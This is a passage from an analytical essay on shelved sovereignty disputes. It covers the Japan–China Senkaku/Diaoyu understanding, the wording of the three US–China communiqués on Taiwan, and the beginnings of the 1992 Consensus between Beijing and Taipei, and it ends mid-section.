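Japan and China also postponed a question of sovereignty, but they never put the postponement in writing, and Japan now denies that it happened. The dispute is over five small islands and three rocks in the East China Sea, which Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. They lie about 170 kilometers from Taiwan and 330 from the Chinese mainland, and the largest covers 3.6 square kilometers. Japan controls the islands, and nobody lives there now, although they once had a factory that dried bonito.

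Japan dates its title to January 1895, when its cabinet annexed the islands after ten years of surveys found no inhabitants and no sign of Chinese control. The United States governed them along with Okinawa after the Second World War and handed both back in 1972. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Senkaku Islands* (2013), stresses that neither Beijing nor Taipei officially claimed them until 1971, after a UN-backed survey found that the nearby seabed might hold a lot of oil.

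China says that the islands belonged to Taiwan and that the Ming dynasty included them in its naval defenses. It says Japan seized them during the war of 1894–95 and kept them under the Treaty of Shimonoseki, which ceded Taiwan and the islands belonging to it. The Allies declared in 1943 that Japan must return what it had taken from China, so China argues that the islands should have gone back with Taiwan. The government in Taipei claims them on similar grounds. Japan answers that it annexed the islands three months before the treaty, and that there is no record of anyone mentioning them in the treaty talks.

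Japan treats China's decades of silence after 1895 as acquiescence, which in law means consent inferred from a failure to protest. Japan therefore has a strong reason not to admit that sovereignty over the islands is unsettled, and China has an equally strong reason to want that admission.

### What the leaders said in 1972 and 1978

Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka went to Beijing in September 1972 to establish diplomatic relations. Late in his third meeting with Premier Zhou Enlai, he asked what Zhou thought about the islands. In the Japanese minutes, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive published as *Record of the Third Meeting between Prime Minister Tanaka and Premier Zhou* (1972), Zhou replies, "I do not want to discuss the Senkakus at this time." He blames oil for the problem and then asks how soon the two countries can exchange embassies. Tanaka does not respond to his comments about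 the islands.

The Chinese version is longer. In October 2012 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed an exchange in which Tanaka explains that he may face trouble at home if he does not raise the islands. After Zhou mentions the oil, Tanaka says, "We need not talk about it anymore. Let's discuss it in the future." Zhou agrees and adds that some issues need time. The historian Daqing Yang compares the two versions in *Was there a "Tacit Agreement" between China and Japan in 1972?* and notes that Japanese scholars' explanations for the difference range from deliberate erasure to poor note-taking by diplomats who were not stenographers. The surviving Japanese text is a copy typed in 1988, and China has not released its full record.

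Deng Xiaoping, then vice premier, raised the islands when he came to Tokyo in October 1978 for the ratification of a peace treaty. According to the Japanese minutes, published by the Wilson Center as *Record of Meeting between Prime Minister Fukuda and Vice Premier Deng* (1978), he brought them up at the end of his second meeting with Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda, as though he had just remembered them. He said they did not need to discuss such things in a meeting like this one. He added that his generation might lack the wisdom to resolve the issue, but the next would probably have more. Fukuda thanked him for a frank exchange on global issues and did not mention the islands.

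In private Deng had proposed leaving the question alone, but at a press conference the same day he said that Japan had already agreed to this twice. He told reporters that when the two countries established relations, "both parties promised to leave the issue aside", and that they had done much the same in negotiating the peace treaty. He said he did not mind if they shelved it for ten years.

### Deng's formula

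In May 1979 Deng suggested to Zenko Suzuki, a member of the Japanese parliament, that while the dispute remained unsettled the two countries could develop the resources near the islands together without addressing sovereignty. China made the offer formally in June. Deng later proposed the same approach to the Philippines for the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs breaks the formula into four elements in *Set aside dispute and pursue joint development*. The first is that sovereignty over the territory belongs to China. The others are that the parties may postpone discussing sovereignty when they cannot yet settle it, that they may develop the disputed territory jointly, and that this cooperation should create the conditions for an eventual settlement.

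Japan could not have adopted the formula as the ministry states it, because of the first element. A neutral version would not have said who owned the islands, or would have had each side state its own claim. Even then, Japan would have had to accept that a dispute existed, and perhaps negotiate over the oil and gas. Japan had no written protection like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, under which signing conceded nothing.

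### The quarrel over whether anyone agreed

The Japanese government maintains that there was no agreement to shelve the question of the islands and that no dispute over them exists. Some who believe there was an agreement point out that Tanaka accepted Zhou's proposal to set aside small differences for the sake of larger common interests. The foreign ministry replies that Tanaka did so on September 26, in a discussion of other subjects, a day before the islands came up. It treats Deng's 1978 remark as unilateral.

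Shingo Yamagami, a Japanese diplomat, defends this position in *Reflections on the Issue of the Senkaku Islands* (Yamagami, 2016). In his view, Japan merely heard China out, probably because it already held the islands and saw no reason to argue. He also notes that governments that control a territory often deny that it is disputed. The Soviet Union long did so over the islands it took from Japan in 1945. China denies any dispute over the Paracel Islands, which it controls, but insists that there is one over those Spratly Islands that others control.

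China relies on its own record of 1972 and on Deng's public statement. A 2012 article in China Daily accused Japan's foreign minister, Koichiro Gemba, of quoting only part of the conversation between Tanaka and Zhou, and asked whether he had done so on purpose. Some evidence supports the longer version. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, reported in *Something to Talk About, Again* (2012) that Zhang Xiangshan, an adviser to Zhou in the 1970s, had published a nearly identical account in a Chinese journal fourteen years earlier, so it is unlikely that anyone invented the exchange for the 2012 crisis. But Zhang may have drawn on the same Chinese record as the *People's Daily*, so the two accounts may not be independent.

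The more telling evidence comes from Japanese politicians and officials, who had no obvious reason to help China's case. British documents released in 2015 show that Suzuki, by then prime minister, told Margaret Thatcher in 1982 that Japan had agreed with Deng to maintain the status quo and in effect shelve the dispute. Deng had proposed joint development to him three years earlier. Takakazu Kuriyama, a senior diplomat who had worked on the 1972 negotiations, also believed that the leaders had reached a tacit agreement. In 2013 Hiromu Nonaka, a former chief cabinet secretary, said in Beijing that Tanaka had told him soon after the talks that the two sides had decided to shelve the issue (The Japan Times, 2013). Nonaka's account is secondhand and came four decades later, but Suzuki was speaking to an ally as head of government, when the matter was not controversial.

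So leaders on both sides probably understood that neither would press the question. That is less than China claims, because even in the Chinese record Tanaka and Zhou agree only to talk later. They do not discuss whether either country may pass laws about the islands, send ships there, arrest fishermen or build a harbor in the meantime.

### What the two governments did with the quiet

The main benefit of shelving the dispute was the peace treaty that China and Japan signed in August 1978. That April, more than a hundred Chinese fishing boats, some of them armed, had gathered near the islands, and the treaty talks might well have failed if either government had insisted on settling who owned the islands.

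Japan and China signed a fisheries agreement in 1997. It set up a jointly managed zone farther north and left existing practice in place south of 27 degrees north, an area that includes the waters around the islands. In accompanying letters, each government indicated that it did not intend to apply its fishing laws to the other's boats in that southern area. This rule resembles the practice in the Southern Ocean. But the agreement concerned the wider economic zones, and Japan continued to enforce its laws in the territorial sea, within 12 nautical miles of the islands.

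In June 2008 China and Japan announced an understanding on gas. Without prejudice to either country's legal position, they would jointly develop an area of seabed well to the north of the islands, and Japanese companies could invest in a field that China was already developing. The understanding was the closest they came to Deng's formula, although it did not apply to the seabed around the islands. In July 2010 they began negotiating a treaty to carry it out, but China postponed the next round two months later, after a collision at sea.

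### Four disputed breaches

In February 1992 China adopted a law on its territorial sea that named the islands as Chinese territory. Chinese officials had disagreed about whether to name them, as Kazuyoshi Nishikura discusses in *Reexamination of the Process of the Enactment of China's Territorial Sea Law* (2017). Kuriyama thought the tacit agreement implied a "standstill rule" against either country acting unilaterally to improve its position. He held that both countries had ignored the rule, but that the trouble began with this law. China could reply that the law only restated a claim it had never given up. The law changed little at sea for years, and Chinese government patrol ships did not enter the islands' territorial waters until December 2008.

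On September 7, 2010, a Chinese trawler struck two Japanese coast guard vessels near the islands. Japan arrested the captain and held him for more than two weeks under its domestic law, then released him without trial. In 2004, Japan had quickly deported seven Chinese activists who landed on the islands, and many in China saw the longer detention as a new assertion of Japanese jurisdiction. Japan considered it a normal response to the ramming of its ships. In October, Foreign Minister Seiji Maehara told parliament that there had been no agreement to shelve the issue. Yang describes his statement as the government breaking its silence, and China called it a complete breach of trust.

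Two years later, on September 11, 2012, Japan's national government bought three of the islands from their private Japanese owner, apparently to keep them from Shintaro Ishihara, the nationalist governor of Tokyo, who had announced a plan to buy them. The government had been renting them since 2002, so the purchase changed little in practice. Yamagami argues that it transferred property under Japanese law without affecting sovereignty, and that only something like building a port or stationing people there would have had international significance. In a document published in Beijing Review (2012), the Chinese government condemned the "nationalization" as contrary to the understanding between the older generation of leaders.

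Chinese government ships then began regular patrols. According to Yamagami, they had entered the islands' territorial waters well over 50 times by the end of August 2013. Japan considers the patrols the clearest attempt to change the status quo by force, while China presents them as law enforcement in its own waters.

Each government could say that the other had broken the understanding first. If the rule was that neither side should change its domestic law, China broke it in 1992. If the rule was that Japan should not exercise more authority over the islands, Japan arguably broke it in 2010 or 2012. If the rule barred only physical changes, the patrols broke it but the purchase did not. The leaders of the 1970s never chose among these rules, so there was no text to check an accusation against. Yang points out that an unwritten agreement depends on trust between the people who made it and,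 after they are gone, on what each government remembers.

Because the agreement was unwritten, each side also had a legal reason to act. Here, unlike in Antarctica, nothing prevents Chinese patrols or Japanese arrests from later serving as evidence of control. Japan has a further reason to maintain control, because the United States has promised to defend territory under Japanese administration, including the islands, though it takes no position on who owns them.

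However, it is far from certain that a written agreement would have survived. By Yamagami's figures, Chinese military spending grew about fivefold in the decade before 2013 and was 1.7 times Japan's by 2012. In 1978 China could hardly have taken or patrolled the islands, so shelving the dispute required little of it, but by 2012 shelving required restraint. Such a shift in power can break an agreement however it is worded. The gas understanding was in writing and still went largely unfulfilled. With a written agreement, both governments could at least have known in 2012 whether a purchase was allowed before Japan made one.

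### The four points of November 2014

For two years after the purchase, Japan refused to acknowledge a dispute. When a Chinese general suggested in June 2013 that China and its neighbors put their maritime disputes aside, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga replied that there was no territorial dispute to resolve, according to The Japan Times' *Suga reiterates stance on Senkakus* (2013). Fravel had suggested in 2012 that Japan could acknowledge that the leaders had discussed the islands and put the matter off. Japan would not have to alter its claim, and China could treat the acknowledgment as the common ground it wanted.

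On November 7, 2014, after talks in Beijing between State Councilor Yang Jiechi and Japan's national security adviser, Shotaro Yachi, the two governments each published a differently worded version of a four-point consensus. The third point of the Japanese version, *Regarding Discussions toward Improving Japan-China Relations*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the two sides "had different views as to the emergence of" tense situations in the East China Sea, including the waters around the Senkakus. Japan could read this as a disagreement about why tensions had risen. China's English version, in the Chinese foreign ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets National Security Advisor of Japan Shotaro Yachi* (2014), refers to "different positions" on the tensions over the Diaoyu Islands. China Daily's *Neighbors agree they'll 'gradually' resume talks* (2014) left out the tensions and reported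 that the two countries had acknowledged different positions on the islands themselves.

This was constructive ambiguity, and neither government had to sign the other's words. Xi Jinping and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe met three days later. The Japan Times (2014) reported that Foreign Minister Fumio Kishida confirmed the day after the meeting that Japan's position had not changed, although many in China believed that Japan had made a major concession.

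The four points allowed the two countries to resume high-level talks without settling whether a dispute existed. The countries also promised to prevent the situation from getting worse and to set up a crisis-management mechanism. A communication system between their armed forces began operating in June 2018. It left open whether it applied to the waters around the islands, and it did not cover the coast guards, whose ships meet there most often.

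### Patrols and protests in 2026

Japanese and Chinese coast guard ships faced off near the islands in July 2026, and each side claimed to have driven the other out of its waters, according to CNA's *Japan, China coast guards face off near disputed islands* (2026). From August 9 to October 21, Chinese ships spent 74 consecutive days in the contiguous zone, the band just outside the territorial sea. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *日本：中國海警船在釣魚島附近連續航行中斷，或與颱風有關* (2026) that they may have left because of a typhoon.

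On November 26 two Chinese coast guard ships entered the territorial waters around the islands and approached a Japanese fishing boat. Japan's coast guard counted this as the fifth such approach of the year, according to Sputnik's *媒体：两艘中国海警船驶入钓鱼岛水域，逼近一艘日本渔船* (2026). The article described the patrols as a way to turn China's claim into actual jurisdiction. China's coast guard said it had expelled another fishing boat on December 5 and 6, and the Chinese military reported air patrols over the East China Sea in response to what it called Japanese provocations, according to Global Times' *CCG expels intruding Japanese boat from China's Diaoyu Dao territorial waters* (2026).

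After the November incident, the Chinese foreign ministry urged Japan to abide by the four-point consensus, as Xinhua reported in *China lodges protest with Japan over its vessels' illegal intrusion into waters* (2026). Japan could make the same demand about the Chinese patrols. Both governments promised in 2014 to keep the situation from getting worse, but neither version of the consensus contains a rule on who may fish near the islands or whose coast guard may order a boat to leave.

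## The US–China communiqués on Taiwan

The United States and China issued their first joint communiqué in Shanghai in February 1972, at the end of President Richard Nixon's visit. It records their disagreement over Taiwan by stating each side's position in that side's own words. Two more communiqués followed, in 1979 and 1982. Both governments still cite all three but disagree about what the United States accepted in them.

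Taiwan has had a separate government since 1949, when Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war and moved the Republic of China there. In 1972 Chiang and the Communists in Beijing each claimed to govern all of China, including the island. The United States recognized Chiang's government, had a treaty to defend it and kept about 8,200 military personnel on Taiwan. The United States had no claim of its own, so a communiqué between Washington and Beijing could settle only what the United States would say about who owned the island and what it would do about its troops and weapons.

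### Zhou's case for open disagreement

Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, took a draft communiqué to Beijing in October 1971, four months before the president's visit. The draft emphasized common interests, and Zhou Enlai rejected it. According to the Nixon Foundation, Zhou said that a text that omitted the two countries' fundamental differences would have an "untruthful appearance". He compared the draft to the banal documents the Soviets signed with no intention of observing.

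Zhou's own draft, which came two days later, set out Chinese views at length and left rows of dots where Kissinger could fill in the American ones. Kissinger objected that no president could sign a document that said revolution was the irresistible trend of history and the people's revolutionary struggles were just. The second phrase was removed, but the first is still in the published text, in the paragraph that opens "The Chinese side stated". Nixon could tolerate it there because nobody could mistake it for his own view.

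PBS's *Shanghai Communiqué Issued* credits Zhou with the idea of separate statements. That seems right for the document as a whole, but Kissinger's first draft, from October 22, already gave Zhou's and Nixon's positions on Taiwan in separate sentences. The Office of the Historian's *American and Chinese Drafts of the Joint Communiqué* (1971) includes most of the successive versions. The first draft also had the core of the final American statement, that the United States "acknowledges" a view held by all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait.

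The two sides took longer to agree on how the United States would respond to that view. In the first American draft, the United States "takes note of" the position. Zhou's draft of October 24 dropped this phrase and had the United States promise to encourage the Chinese to settle "this internal question" peacefully by themselves, and not to carry out or support any activity aimed at separating Taiwan from China. The next morning, instead of these promises, Kissinger offered a stronger verb, writing that the United States "does not challenge" the position. The Chinese accepted that wording in the evening but kept a promise about separation. Kissinger left the promise out again in his third draft later that night, and it is not in the final text.

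"Takes note of" would have recorded only that Washington had heard the Chinese view, while "does not challenge" also restrains what American officials may say about it. Kissinger knew this was a concession. According to the summary of his last meeting with Zhou in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*, he cautioned that he was ahead of official policy and could not guarantee Nixon's agreement.

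Kissinger had also given the missing promise orally, telling Zhou on October 21 that the United States would not support or encourage an independence movement on Taiwan. He said that if Zhou could name any American who was doing so, the president would remove that person. An *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations, the State Department's documentary series, records that back in Washington, Nixon said they ought to be smart enough to work out "some fuzzy language" on Taiwan for the communiqué. In February Nixon opened his talks with Zhou by saying that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, which he never said in public.

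### The last two nights

When the delegations met again in February 1972, American troops were the main obstacle. China wanted a commitment to withdraw all of them. Kissinger resisted the phrase "final withdrawal" because it would have made the administration seem to have conceded too much. They eventually agreed that complete withdrawal was the American "ultimate objective", tied to the prospect of a peaceful settlement. In the meantime, the United States would reduce its forces "as the tension in the area diminishes".

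Late on February 25, Vice Foreign Minister Qiao Guanhua accepted this wording. Kissinger went to check it with Nixon, who wanted one change. The draft expressed American interest in a peaceful settlement "by the Chinese themselves", and Nixon preferred a reference to the Chinese on both sides of the Strait. Qiao agreed at first, then reported that Zhou saw no need for the change. The phrase stayed as drafted, but according to the White House record of that night's session, Qiao added that China would not object if the Americans explained it that way in public.

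Secretary of State William Rogers had taken no part in these talks. Winston Lord, Kissinger's aide, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that Rogers and his Asia specialist, Marshall Green, first saw the communiqué after the American delegation left Beijing for Hangzhou, and called it a disaster. Lord's account may be slightly unfair to the White House, since an Office of the Historian summary records Kissinger telling the Chinese on February 21 that Rogers had seen portions of the draft. By the time Rogers objected to the finished version, China's Politburo had approved it.

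Kissinger went back to Qiao that night with three changes Rogers wanted in the Taiwan paragraph. Rogers thought "all Chinese" sounded excessive and preferred "the Chinese". He wanted to say that the United States did not challenge "this" rather than "that position". He also revived Nixon's point about both sides of the Strait. Qiao refused all three and warned that there would be no communiqué if Kissinger persisted. Kissinger withdrew them.

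The more serious objection concerned the defense treaty with Taiwan. The draft reaffirmed American commitments to South Korea and Japan. PBS says it named every American treaty partner in Asia except Taiwan, but the October drafts name only those two, and in Hangzhou Kissinger said that the Philippines and Thailand, also allies, would feel slighted. He first suggested a general statement that the United States would maintain its existing commitments. Qiao replied that this would obviously cover Chiang Kai-shek. Kissinger then offered to remove the word "commitment" and refer instead to "close ties" with and "support" for South Korea and "friendly relations" with Japan.

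The negotiators still had to choose a verb for what the United States would do with its existing bonds with Japan. According to the White House record of the Hangzhou session, they considered "strengthen", "foster", "promote" and, at Lord's suggestion, "cherish" before settling on "develop". Qiao complained that this had taken about an hour. The published text therefore mentions no defense treaties, and Taiwan's absence no longer stands out.

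The next day, Kissinger told reporters in Shanghai that the treaty with Taiwan still stood, a point missing from the communiqué. The Chinese had known that he would. He later told Taipei's ambassador that they would not endorse a text that reaffirmed the treaty, but that they had also refrained from attacking it in the communiqué.

### What the American sentences commit Washington to

The U.S. government's *Shanghai Communiqué of 28 February 1972* (1972) gives China's position on Taiwan first. The Chinese side states that the People's Republic is the only legal government of China, that Taiwan is a Chinese province, and that the island's "liberation" is an internal affair. It also rejects five alternatives, including "two Chinas", an independent Taiwan and the idea that the island's status is undetermined.

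In its statement, the United States first "acknowledges" that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" hold that there is one China and that it includes Taiwan. This was true of the two governments, though each meant a different China. Acknowledging that people hold a view means accepting only that they hold it, just as a judge can acknowledge that both parties to a lawsuit believe a house is theirs without deciding who owns it.

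The next sentence is "The United States Government does not challenge that position." A week later, Nixon told his cabinet that officials should treat this as neither endorsement nor rejection, and that the question was one for the Chinese. Less than a year earlier, a State Department spokesman had called sovereignty over Taiwan unsettled because Japan had renounced the island in its 1951 peace treaty without naming a recipient. The United States never withdrew that view, but it mostly stopped contradicting Beijing in public.

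At least in English, this wording did not recognize Chinese sovereignty, although the Nixon Foundation writes that it did. The sentences do not identify the government of the one China. When Ambassador James Shen told Kissinger on March 1 that people in Taipei read the communiqué as recognizing Beijing's claim to the island, Kissinger called that reading foolish. The Republic of China's name appears nowhere in the document, and Shen complained that his country now looked like a "non-nation". Kissinger conceded that the criticism of this omission was fair.

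China promised just as little. Both sides agreed that countries should settle international disputes without force, but Beijing does not consider Taiwan an international dispute, so it could accept the principle and still reserve the right to attack. Kissinger's first draft had Zhou observing that China "has not chosen force of arms" to resolve the issue, but the final text includes no such statement and mentions peaceful settlement only as an American interest.

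The phrase about tension in the area caused trouble almost at once, because officials began explaining what it meant. Rogers told Shen that it referred to the war in Vietnam, and a State Department spokesman said publicly that some 6,000 of the Americans on Taiwan were there to support operations in Southeast Asia. Kissinger was alarmed, because he had promised the Chinese not to make that link in public. On March 6, Nixon also instructed the cabinet not to elaborate on the troop language or repeat the defense commitment again, which might provoke a rebuttal from Beijing. According to the same volume of White House papers, Kissinger told Shen that the communiqué was not a treaty, so it was better to keep its language vague.

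### "Acknowledges" in English and Chinese

On January 1, 1979, the United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing. In the communiqué announcing the change, the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. The English text thus uses a weaker verb for the claim to Taiwan than for the recognition of the government.

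The Chinese text of the 1979 communiqué uses *chengren* (承认) for both "recognizes" and "acknowledges". *Chengren* is the ordinary diplomatic word for recognition, though in other settings it can also mean "admit". The 1972 Chinese text had translated "acknowledges" as *renshi dao* (认识到), which is closer to "is aware" or "realizes". The English verb stayed the same in 1979, but the Chinese wording moved much closer to Beijing's view.

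Senators noticed the difference between the English and Chinese texts. At hearings in early 1979, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told them that Washington regarded the English text, with its word "acknowledge", as binding. China had no reason to agree. Even in Chinese, the object of the verb is "the Chinese position", so an American lawyer could argue that the United States had recognized only the existence of a position, though an ordinary Chinese reader would probably find this strained.

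The English wording also changed, though this gets less attention. The 1972 communiqué attributed the one-China view to all Chinese on either side of the Strait, while the 1979 communiqué called it "the Chinese position", a phrase that does not depend on what anyone in Taiwan believes. The 1979 text also dropped the sentence saying that the United States did not challenge this view, along with the reference to a peaceful settlement. Each government addressed the settlement in a separate statement instead. The United States said it expected the Chinese to settle the matter peacefully, and China said the manner of reunification was entirely an internal affair.

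President Jimmy Carter also gave notice that he would end the defense treaty with Taiwan, and he withdrew the remaining troops. Deng Xiaoping learned at the last moment that the Americans meant to resume arms sales to Taiwan after a one-year pause. He objected angrily but went ahead with normalization, leaving the issue to be resolved later.

### Two American glosses and a third communiqué

Congress thought Carter had left Taiwan too exposed, so it passed the Taiwan Relations Act by large majorities, and he signed it in April 1979. Under the act, American recognition of Beijing rests on the expectation that Taiwan's future will be decided peacefully. Any attempt to decide it otherwise, including by boycott or embargo, would be of "grave concern" to the United States. The government must make available the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself adequately, and the president and Congress must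 judge what to provide solely by Taiwan's needs. The United States must also keep the capacity to resist force against the island.

The act does not require the United States to fight. If Taiwan is threatened, the president has to inform Congress, and the two decide on a response. This allows the strategic ambiguity about American intervention described earlier. The act also does not assign sovereignty over the island. Despite the loss of recognition, American law treats Taiwan as though it were still a foreign state, with a nominally private institute in place of an embassy.

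China regards the act as a violation of the 1979 agreement, and it pressed for an end to arms sales when Ronald Reagan took office. The third communiqué, of August 17, 1982, comes closest to a rule of conduct. In it, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan, that its sales would not exceed the recent level in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". China described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy".

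The text does not explain what would be finally resolved. Beijing took it to mean that the sales would end. It also denied that its own sentence about peaceful reunification was a condition, because it would not bargain with foreigners over how to treat a province. Reagan read the two statements as linked, and wrote in a secret memorandum signed the same day that any reduction in sales depended absolutely on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. He added that Taiwan's defenses must be maintained relative to China's. On this reading, American sales could increase if Chinese forces grew.

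Taipei received a different kind of reassurance. In July 1982 James Lilley, the American representative there, conveyed to President Chiang Ching-kuo six points now known as the Six Assurances. He said the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It would not mediate between the two sides or press Taiwan to negotiate, and it had not changed its position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

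That last assurance did the most to preserve the American reading. After three communiqués, Beijing could plausibly have argued that Washington's repeated acknowledgments amounted to consent, much as Japan argues that China's silence about the Senkakus did. By telling Taipei that nothing had changed, the United States put an objection on record. But the assurances were private for years, and the cables behind them were declassified only in 2020. The United States wrote both the assurances and the act after the fact, and neither binds China, which never accepted them. Antarctic claimants, by contrast, are protected by a clause that all their rivals signed.

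The 1982 limits on arms sales did not last. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which was hard to reconcile with any ceiling based on sales from around 1980. China protested that he had broken the communiqué, and the document's plain wording supported that claim.

### "One China" as a principle and as a policy

Beijing's one-China *principle* is a claim about sovereignty, which holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the People's Republic is its only legal government. Washington's one-China *policy* describes US conduct. The United States recognizes the government in Beijing, acknowledges that government's view of Taiwan without adopting it, deals with Taipei unofficially and sells it weapons. American officials usually cite the three communiqués, the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances as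 the policy's basis. Chinese officials cite only the communiqués and often say that the United States has committed itself to the principle. The two phrases are easily confused in headlines, which has at times suited both governments.

The US position on Taiwanese independence developed outside the communiqués. The United States says in the 1982 communiqué that it has no intention of pursuing "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", but it does not say in any of the three that it "does not support" independence. Kissinger made that statement to Zhou in private, Bill Clinton made it publicly in Shanghai in 1998, and later administrations mostly repeated it.

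The United States takes no side when it says it does not support Taiwan's independence. Washington signals to Taiwan's leaders that they should not expect American help if they declare a new state, but it could still accept independence if Beijing and Taipei ever agreed to it. If it said it "opposed" independence, it would commit itself against that outcome, and China could ask it to act on that commitment, for example by pressing a Taiwanese president to abandon a referendum or a constitutional change. American presidents have used "oppose" more narrowly. In 2003, George W. Bush, standing beside China's premier, said he opposed any unilateral decision by China or Taiwan to change the status quo, which covered an invasion as much as a declaration of independence.

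In 2022, the State Department removed from its online fact sheet on Taiwan the statement that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. It restored the phrase within weeks after China complained, then dropped it again in February 2025. That December, Donald Trump's National Security Strategy said the United States "does not support" any unilateral change to the status quo in the Strait, whereas earlier administrations had said they opposed one. The weaker wording therefore now applied to a Chinese use of force as well as to Taiwan independence.

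The two governments' accounts of their leaders' conversations also diverge. According to the Chinese readout of a November 2025 phone call between Trump and Xi Jinping, Xi described Taiwan's return as part of the postwar international order, and Trump said he understood how important the Taiwan question was to China. Trump's post about the call did not mention Taiwan.

Trump and Xi held a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September Xi asked that the United States "oppose" Taiwan's independence. On November 19, Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Trump had said the United States "does not support" it. If the report is accurate, Trump used the older formula instead of the verb Xi had requested. Beijing still had good reason to publicize the remark, since the State Department had removed the same words from its website the year before. But each government writes its own readout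 without needing the other's approval, so a remark reported by Xinhua is much weaker evidence of American policy than a sentence that both sides spent a night negotiating.

### Did the wording keep the peace?

There has been no war over Taiwan since 1972, and admirers of the formula give it much of the credit. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that it was meant to postpone the issue so that the two countries could pursue parallel policies elsewhere. It clearly did that, but it is harder to show that it also prevented a war, because several other things would have discouraged one.

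China could not have taken Taiwan in 1972. Kissinger told Shen that he expected no attack for three or four years because Beijing lacked the military capability, and Shen agreed, citing Soviet pressure on China's northern border. Fear of Moscow also gave Washington and Beijing a reason to set Taiwan aside. Zhou did not seem to be in a hurry. In the American record of his October 1971 talks, he ranked Taiwan below Vietnam and Korea as a danger, partly because the sea separated the two sides and partly because Chiang also believed in one China. Mao Zedong is on record telling Kissinger in 1973 that China could wait a hundred years, though Lord thought Mao had said it to Nixon.

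The timing also counts against giving the wording too much credit. In the two serious crises of the early Cold War, in 1954–55 and 1958, China shelled islands that Chiang held just off the mainland. The Strait was then fairly quiet for more than a decade before anyone drafted a communiqué. The next major crisis came in 1995–96, when all three communiqués were in force. After Taiwan's president visited the United States, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. If anything restrained Beijing in those months, it was more likely the carriers than the communiqués' use of the word "acknowledges".

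However, none of the rival explanations fully accounts for the peace. It has lasted 35 years since the Soviet Union, the common enemy, collapsed in 1991. Chinese weakness explains the peace of the 1970s well but is a poor explanation for the 2020s. Deterrence has been present throughout, but it can only make war more damaging, and a government that thinks it is about to lose the island for good may fight despite terrible damage. The American formula made losing Taiwan look less likely because Washington did not recognize a separate Taiwanese state or say that it wanted one. This allowed Chinese leaders to tell their public that reunification was only delayed.

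The wording and deterrence are therefore better seen as parts of one arrangement. The balance of power between China and Taiwan has shifted enormously since 1972, as it did in the earlier invented example, but American forces and arms sales kept the expected losses from a war high. The communiqués kept waiting tolerable and opened the way to trade that both countries would lose by fighting. How much each contributed to peace is uncertain, and a blockade or invasion next year would make the wording look far less important.

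The formula may also have lasted because each side expected time to help it. Kissinger assured Zhou in October 1971 that "we understand the evolution we are aiming for". Five months later he told Shen that the deaths of Mao and Zhou would cause an upheaval in China, and that Washington and Taipei should keep their relationship alive until then. These assurances gave both men reason to be patient, although they were unlikely to both prove correct.

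### The people who were not asked

Nobody from Taiwan helped write any of the three communiqués. Shen heard the American explanation of the first one after Nixon had come home. Even if the Americans had consulted his government, it could not have claimed to speak for the island's population. Chiang ruled under martial law, which lasted until 1987, and most of the people he governed came from families that had lived on Taiwan long before the Nationalists arrived. Some of them wanted independence and could be imprisoned for advocating it. The statement that "all Chinese" on the island's side of the Strait believed in one China therefore described the regime's position.

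The 1972 sentence has become less accurate over time and would be wrong as a description of opinion today. Taiwan has elected its presidents directly since 1996. In recent surveys by National Chengchi University in Taipei, more than 60 percent of respondents call themselves Taiwanese only, about 30 percent both Taiwanese and Chinese, and fewer than 3 percent Chinese only. The 1979 version avoids the problem by attributing the view to "the Chinese", but it leaves out Taiwan's people.

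Defenders of the communiqués can reply that the islanders did better under them than under the likely alternatives. Washington would have had little basis for arming Taiwan if it had accepted Beijing's claim outright. If it had insisted that Taiwan was a separate state, there might have been no opening to China and perhaps a war. With the question left open, Taiwan became rich and democratic and kept governing itself. This is a strong argument about results, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. The arrangement has also hurt the islanders, since most countries do not recognize their government and the United Nations excludes it.

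In 2000, Clinton tried to correct the omission with another American interpretation, saying that Beijing and Taipei must resolve their differences peacefully and "with the assent of the people of Taiwan". China holds that all Chinese people should decide the island's future, and Taiwan's 23 million people are less than 2 percent of them.

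## The 1992 Consensus between Beijing and Taipei

Beijing and Taipei found a way to deal with each other directly while disagreeing about which of them was China. Their formula is known as the 1992 Consensus, though the name dates from 2000 and many Taiwanese politicians deny that there was any consensus. Between 2008 and 2016, the two governments used it to negotiate about flights, trade and crime. Since then, Beijing has treated it mainly as a condition that Taipei must accept before talks.

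### Registered mail and the meaning of "China"

In 1987 Taiwan began letting its residents visit relatives on the mainland, and people soon needed documents certified and lost letters traced across the Strait. The two governments refused official contact, so each created a nominally private body to negotiate on its behalf. Taipei set up the Straits Exchange Foundation (SEF) in November 1990, and Beijing followed with the Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits (ARATS) in December 1991.

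Representatives of the two bodies met in Beijing in March 1992. ARATS insisted on a statement about "one China", while SEF held that lost mail had nothing to do with politics, as Chen and Cohen recount in *China-Taiwan Relations Re-Examined* (2019). Taipei nevertheless prepared an answer. The Kuomintang (KMT), Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist Party, was still in power there, and on August 1 a council chaired by President Lee Teng-hui adopted a resolution that both sides agreed there was only one China but gave the phrase different meanings. According to the resolution, Beijing meant the People's Republic, while Taipei meant the Republic of China, which had sovereignty over the whole country but currently governed only Taiwan and some smaller islands.

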